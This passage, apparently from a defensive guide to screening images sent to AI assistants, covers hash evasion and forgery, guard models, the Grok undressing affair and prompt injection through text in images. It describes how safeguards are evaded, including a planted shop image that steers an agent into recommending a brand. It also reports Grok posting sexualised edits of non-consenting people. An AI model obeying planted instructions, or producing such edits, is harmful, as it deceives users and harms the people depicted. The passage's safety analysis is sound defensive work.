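Apple also planned to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had independently submitted, so that no single government could add a picture to the list.

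Apple's system was vulnerable because every phone had to contain NeuralHash. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) notes that the code was already in iOS 14.3. On 18 August an outsider published a working version, and within hours someone else had produced two different pictures with the same hash, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) on Michael Tsai's blog. Apple replied that the published version wasn't the final one.

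Hiding the match result helps little once the hash function is public. Anyone who has a listed photo can compare its hash with that of an altered copy as often as they like, without sending anything to Apple. Jain and colleagues assumed this unlimited access. When the check runs on a server, the operator can record each attempted upload, and the sender learns at most whether the picture got through.

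A server doesn't keep a hash function secret forever, though. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel were able to run PhotoDNA using leaked code.

Forged matches also undermine Apple's promise that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion, because the calculation behind it covers only accidental matches. NeuralHash had produced 3 false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photos, and Apple based its calculation on a rate about 33 times higher. But someone who can forge one match can forge 30 and send them all to the same person. The second hash and the human reviewers provided the protection against this.

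Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. In a letter quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that the company couldn't carry it out without endangering users' security and privacy. He feared that a tool for finding one kind of content would create demand to search for others. His reasons had more to do with surveillance than with people evading the checks.

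Apple kept a different on-phone check that warns children before they view or send a nude picture. In the 2021 design, this check sent no reports to Apple or the police, so a forged match could do little more than cause a needless warning or, for a child under 13, a needless notification to the parents.

The privacy objection is weaker for most assistants because the user has already chosen to send the picture to the operator's server. An assistant that runs entirely on the phone would raise both of Apple's problems again.

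### Why operators combine defences

Keeping the hash list secret protects against forged matches more than against evasion. An attacker needs the hash of a listed image to forge a match, but someone trying to evade the check needs only the picture they already have. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent forgery because, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, anyone who has a listed image and knows the hash function can compute the hash.

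Companies therefore often run several checks. The Tech Coalition is an industry group of 60 companies that work together against child abuse online. According to its *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 members use PhotoDNA, 21 use the hash in Thorn's Safer, 13 use PDQ and 17 have their own systems.

If an altered picture has a 50% chance of getting past one hash and a 40% chance of getting past another, and the two fail independently, it has a 20% chance of getting past both. Refusing a picture when either hash matches reduces misses, but someone trying to make a harmless picture match then has to fool only one hash. Requiring both to match makes such forgeries harder but misses more altered pictures. An operator can use both rules, refusing a picture when either hash matches but reporting it without human review, if at all, only when both match.

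Perceptual hashes tend to fail together, since heavy cropping defeats most of them. Facebook's audio matching worked because a screen recording leaves the soundtrack intact. A classifier can play a similar part for still images, because it sorts pictures by what they show, and someone who alters a picture to evade a hash still wants it to show the same thing. Researchers have fooled many image classifiers too, but an attacker would have to get the same altered picture past both the hash and the classifier.

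Limits on repeated attempts help by restricting an attacker's access to the check. If a service accepts 100 images a day from each account, 5,000 attempts would take one account 50 days and 8 million would take about 219 years. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could still make 8 million attempts in 80 days, so the operator also has to look for groups of accounts that send nearly identical pictures. Perceptual hashes are good at matching such pictures, at least when the differences between them are small.

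Repeated attempts also give the check more chances to catch the sender. If each altered abuse image has a 90% chance of getting through, ten images will all get through only 35% of the time. A reviewer who confirms one flag can then look at the sender's other images.

Counting a user's matches can make a weak check more useful, but only if altered abuse images match more often than harmless ones. Jain and colleagues modelled offenders with 1,000 images, 100 of them illegal and altered, and found that these offenders were about as likely as innocent users to reach any given number of matches.

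An offender banned by one company can move to another. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, launched in 2023, lets companies warn one another by sharing "signals", such as hashes, web addresses or account details. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 companies, three of them financial institutions, and 983,602 signals that year. Web addresses made up 58% of the signals and are of little use for checking uploaded images. The 369,230 hashes should be more useful, and so should the 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI, because an assistant receives text as well as images.

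| Action by companies that received signals | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |

The 2024 figures come from Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and the one in the second row covers only CSAM. Actions against accounts fell by more than two-thirds in 2025, even though the number of actively participating companies nearly doubled, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. A single large investigation in 2024 could explain the fall, or offenders may have learned to avoid detection. These counts don't measure how much abuse the programme prevents.

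Sharing can also spread mistakes, because an error like the one with the Colombian cartoon could affect every company that uses the list. In the terrorism database, a match triggers no automatic action, and each company decides what to do. Members can comment on one another's entries, but GIFCT says only about 2% of the hashes have feedback. Five of the members' services involve AI. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT doesn't name it among the members that use the database or are connecting to it, and says those members focus mainly on content that users publish.

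### What a refusal gives away

Apple designed its system so that a sender would never learn which photo had matched. An assistant can't hide this, because the sender sees a refusal within seconds of submitting a picture. They then know that the check flagged that picture, and can change it and try again at once.

The operator can make refusals less informative by using the same wording whichever check raised the flag, and by delaying a ban so that the sender can't tell which upload caused it. But vague refusals also confuse innocent people. The man with the cut hand needs to know that the photo is the problem so he can describe the wound in words instead. An operator could reasonably explain refusals for gore or nudity, where a successful evasion usually does little harm, and say as little as possible about suspected CSAM.

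Guard models with open weights, which anyone can download, create the same problem as NeuralHash on the phone. A sender can test pictures against their own copy for as long as they like without risking an account. The operator can train its copy further on private examples and keep its thresholds secret, but that may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes fool a hidden classifier by studying a similar one. Jain and colleagues note that such attacks don't always work. An operator that uses an open guard model should therefore pair it with at least one check that outsiders can't download. OpenAI gives only vetted organisations access to its CSAM classifier, which should make it harder to study.

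An AI assistant's operator can check the request and the answer as well as the image. A sender who gets an altered image past the hash check and the classifier still has to ask for something, and the request may reveal what the alteration was meant to hide. The model also looks at the image and may refuse, unless instructions in the image mislead it.

The operator can also see an account's earlier activity. Five slightly different versions of one picture, sent within minutes of a refusal, are more suspicious together than any one of them alone. Harmless users crop and resend photos too, so such a series should lead to a slower, more careful check before it counts towards a penalty. New accounts have no history to check, so the operator can give them a lower daily limit on images until they do.

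## What can go wrong only because a model reads the image?

Some images cause harm only once a model combines them with a request, edits them or follows instructions written in them. Platforms had little reason to build checks for these cases.

### Two harmless halves

Suppose someone wants help persuading a friend to try something, and attaches a photo of it. The table shows four versions of the request.

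| | Photo of a beer | Photo of peanuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My friend has given up alcohol. Write a note persuading her to try this." | Harmful | Harmless |
| "My friend has a nut allergy. Write a note persuading her to try this." | Harmless | Harmful |

A gate that scores the photo and the request separately can't judge all four pairs of photo and request correctly, assuming a higher score never makes it allow a pair it would otherwise block. If the beer scores at least as high as the peanuts, a gate that blocks the peanuts with the allergy request will also wrongly block the beer with that request. If the peanuts score higher, a gate that blocks the beer with the request about alcohol will also wrongly block the peanuts with that request. More accurate scores don't help, because the right decision depends on the photo and the request together.

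Scoring the text and the image separately still catches easier pairs. A request to undress the woman in a photo is suspicious whatever the photo shows, so a text classifier can stop it without seeing the image. Anyone testing a check that reads the text and image together should run a text-only check and an image-only check on the same pairs. If either does nearly as well, the test contains few pairs that have to be read together, like the beer and the peanuts.

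### Guard models that read both

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, describe a guard model that takes a user's text, any image, video or audio sent with it, and the assistant's answer. It writes out its reasoning and then gives two verdicts, one on the prompt and one on the answer. The researchers trained it in four steps:

1. They collected 181,000 labelled examples from existing safety datasets.
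2. They gave much larger models the correct labels and had them write the reasoning for each example. A language model then checked the reasoning three times and corrected weak passages.
3. They trained two small models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to imitate this reasoning.
4. They had each small model try every example several times and kept the ones it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On these it practised by reinforcement learning, earning half a point for each correct verdict. It lost points for long reasoning, but only when both verdicts were right.

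The penalty in step 4 cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 and didn't make the verdicts less accurate.

Zhu and colleagues compared their models with several others, including Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model for text and images. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Model | Prompts with images | Answers about images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 38.8 | 42.7 |
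| Qwen3-Omni, a general model with 30 billion | 47.4 | 63.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard with 7 billion | 76.1 | 63.4 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 3 billion | 91.9 | 70.4 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion | 92.4 | 70.6 |

The scores above 90 are inflated because four of the five test sets behind the first column also supplied training data for GuardReasoner-Omni. It had already learned how those datasets define harm. Llama Guard 4 follows Meta's own definitions, so some of its errors are probably due to differences between those definitions and the datasets'.

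Three of those five sets also contain images without any text, so the first column mostly doesn't test combinations. The second column comes from a single set, SPA-VL, which pairs images with text, and its best score is 22 points lower. Part of the drop comes from the task, since the same model also does worse on answers than on prompts when there is only text, but that gap is just 7 points. The image or text in a SPA-VL pair may also be harmful on its own. An operator therefore can't conclude from a score of 92 that the model would catch the beer and the peanuts.

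Each verdict also covers only one prompt and one answer. A user may send the photo in one message and mention the allergy three messages later, so the operator would have to include the earlier conversation in the prompt and test whether the verdicts stay reliable.

At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the 177 tokens of reasoning take about 1.8 seconds, while a guard that answers with a single token, such as SafeVision, avoids almost all of that delay. The version with 3 billion parameters scores within a point of the larger one on images, so it looks like the better choice.

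### The Grok affair

The misuse of ordinary photos reached a new scale in the winter of 2025–26 on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could reply to anyone's photo, mention the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and ask for a change. Grok would then post the edited picture publicly.

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, describes how users on X then increasingly asked Grok to undress people, especially in December. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the launch of the editing feature to 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation,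 Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many.

Most of the people pictured had not asked for the images. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under someone else's post. In several cases, teenagers had posted photos of themselves with an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and strangers then told Grok to sexualise the same photo, which it did. Requests in plain words worked, so nobody needed a trick to get past a filter.

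### How many images were there?

Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model identified the images of women, another classified whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the nine days, or 41% of everything it posted.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the images counted as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million in total.

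Two earlier counts were smaller. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI content, had found roughly one a minute on 31 December. The four counts can be compared as hourly rates.

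| Who counted | Images an hour | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyleaks, 31 December | 60 | Sexualised without consent, in the stream it watched |
| Oh, one day in early January | 6,700 | Sexually suggestive or undressed |
| Conger and colleagues, 31 December to 8 January | 8,300 | Sexualised women |
| CCDH, 29 December to 8 January | 11,400 | Sexualised people of any age or sex |

The last three agree fairly well, given their different definitions. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it comes from the day the surge began.

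None of these totals is a count of victims. CCDH's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would count. CCDH didn't look at the original photos or the prompts, or try to establish consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes.

The figure for children is the least certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age could matter more. If an AI judge wrongly put one image in 400 into this group and people didn't catch the mistakes, they would account for 50 of the 101. Bouchaud checked the youngest-looking people in a similar sample by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. At that rate, Grok would have posted about 7,000 such images in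 CCDH's period. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition is broader than the legal one.

### What X and the regulators did

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited Grok's image tools on its social network to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the editing restriction applied only where such pictures are illegal.

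AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website kept producing sexual content. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that some that X had removed still opened from a direct link.

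Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its own on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a separate case on 26 January, which was also unfinished in early December. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the network. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two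 or three people for most of 2025.

A new EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits AI systems that make realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make CSAM. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A general image editor can fall under the ban if its provider hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists measures discussed in the law's preamble, including classifiers on inputs and outputs.

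The ban may not cover most of what Grok did. A bikini hides the intimate parts, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it doesn't expose more of those parts. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws that define explicit content narrowly would miss much of the harm.

### Which check could have stopped it?

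X already matched uploads against hashes of known CSAM and of intimate pictures that victims had registered. Hash matching didn't help here because the original photos were ordinary and the edited ones were new. A classifier wouldn't have flagged the original photos either.

A check on the wording of requests would have stopped many of the edits, because users asked for them plainly. It would also have annoyed people who wanted to see a cartoon character or themselves in a swimsuit. Users would soon have reworded their requests to get past it.

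X also knew who had posted the photo, information that most assistants lack. It could have let Grok edit a picture of a real person only for the user who posted it. Since nearly all replies that mentioned Grok were under other people's posts, this rule would probably have blocked most of the abuse, at least until people began saving photos and uploading them again.

Checking the finished picture looks like the strongest single defence. Bouchaud sorted 20,000 of Grok's images with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and a manual check of 100 of them confirmed the proportions. If an outsider could do that afterwards, X could have done it before posting the images. Grok made about 490,000 images a day during the surge. At SafeVision's 0.3 seconds per image, two machines, each checking one image at a time, could have kept up.

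The check would work best if it compared the picture before and after the edit. If someone uploads a photo of a person in a bikini at the beach and brightens the sky, the result will still show a bikini, but the edit hasn't removed any clothing. The rule should forbid edits that turn a school photo into a bikini photo.

The quick fall to below 10% suggests that X could have added safeguards sooner, though the restriction to paying users may explain part of the fall.

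### Before and after the picture exists

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for early and late checks on the same pictures. One check reads the request, and a guard model inspects the generator's inputs and outputs, as in the later Images 2.5.

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce pictures that break its rules on violence, sexual content and other subjects. It ran them in an instant mode and in a thinking mode, which reasons before it makes the picture. The thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect more. A separate model judged each picture, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements.

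| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| At least one of them caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Both missed | 27 pictures | 58 pictures |

In instant mode, the prompt check alone would have let through 156 violating pictures and the image check alone 87. Together they missed 27. If their mistakes were independent, about 20 pictures would get past both checks in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. Unlike two perceptual hashes, a check on words and a check on pictures fail mostly in different cases, so a second check of the other type is well worth adding.

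Both checks caught a smaller share of violating pictures in thinking mode, but the violating pictures that got past everything made up 0.8% of all test pictures, compared with 0.9% in instant mode. The thinking model turns many bad requests into acceptable pictures, so fewer violations reach the checks, and the remaining ones are probably harder to recognise.

The true recall may be lower, because the 685 don't include pictures that both the grader and the checks missed. The card also gives no false positive rate for this test, and a check that blocked every picture would score 100%. It doesn't report separate results for prompts that came with an uploaded photo, so the figures don't measure how well ChatGPT would have handled the requests that Grok accepted.

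An assistant that answers in text would probably get different results. Someone who wants a picture has to describe it, which gives a prompt check plenty of text to examine, but a user asking about a photo may type only "What is this?" and leave everything important in the image.

The check on the answer changes even more. A forbidden picture usually shows what is wrong with it, but a harmful text answer may not. "They're delicious, just try a handful" is harmless by itself, but dangerous if the image shows peanuts and the request mentions a peanut allergy. The check on a text answer therefore needs the image and the request as well. Users also usually see text as the model writes it, so the check may flag the harmful part only after they have seen it.

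### Words inside a picture

A model may follow instructions written in an image because it takes in the user's text and the text in the image together. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The risk is greatest for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking through web pages and looking at screenshots. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle, and a shop's page includes a picture containing written instructions for AI assistants to recommend the shop's own brand. If the agent obeys, the user overpays. An agent with access to email or a bank account could do much more damage.

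Here the user is the victim, whereas nearly every other check in an input gate looks for misuse by the user, so a flag on such an image shouldn't count against the account. The agent should usually ignore the text, tell the user and carry on. The gate also has to cover images that the agent fetches itself. If each image takes 0.4 seconds to check, a task with 50 screenshots takes 20 seconds longer, unless the checks run while the agent works.

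One published defence is to train models to treat text in an image as information and to follow instructions only from the user and the operator. This lowers the risk but does not remove it. If a model ignores each planted instruction with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it follows at least one out of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Another defence is to extract the text from the image and run it through the same checks as typed text. But ordinary web pages are full of commands, such as "Accept all cookies" and "Add to basket", so a check that flagged every instruction would be useless. The check has to detect text meant to divert the agent from the user's task.

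Operators can also limit what a successful injection achieves. An agent shopping for a kettle doesn't need access to email, and it can ask the user before it pays for anything. A separate check on the agent's actions can flag those the task doesn't require, such as opening the user's mailbox, even when the gate has missed the text in the image.

### Checking the image that the model gets

A service usually changes an upload before passing it to its model, for example by shrinking it, cutting it into tiles, rotating it or converting it to another format. If the gate prepares its own copy differently, it can check a different picture from the one the model reads.

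Suppose a user sends a screenshot 3,000 pixels wide with letters 20 pixels high. A classifier that shrinks every image to 224 pixels across reduces those letters to about 1.5 pixels, too small for anyone to read. If the model receives the screenshot in full-size tiles, it can read every word. The classifier would then have cleared text that was illegible in its copy, and anyone who knows about the difference in resolution could exploit it.

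The operator can avoid this by preparing the image once and giving the result to both the gate and the model. A classifier that accepts only small images can score the tiles one by one. It should also score the whole image, since a scene may make sense only as a whole. The gate should also check every document page and animation frame that the model will receive.

Hash matching should still run on the original upload. The hashes on the list come from whole images, so a tile cut from a known image would rarely match.
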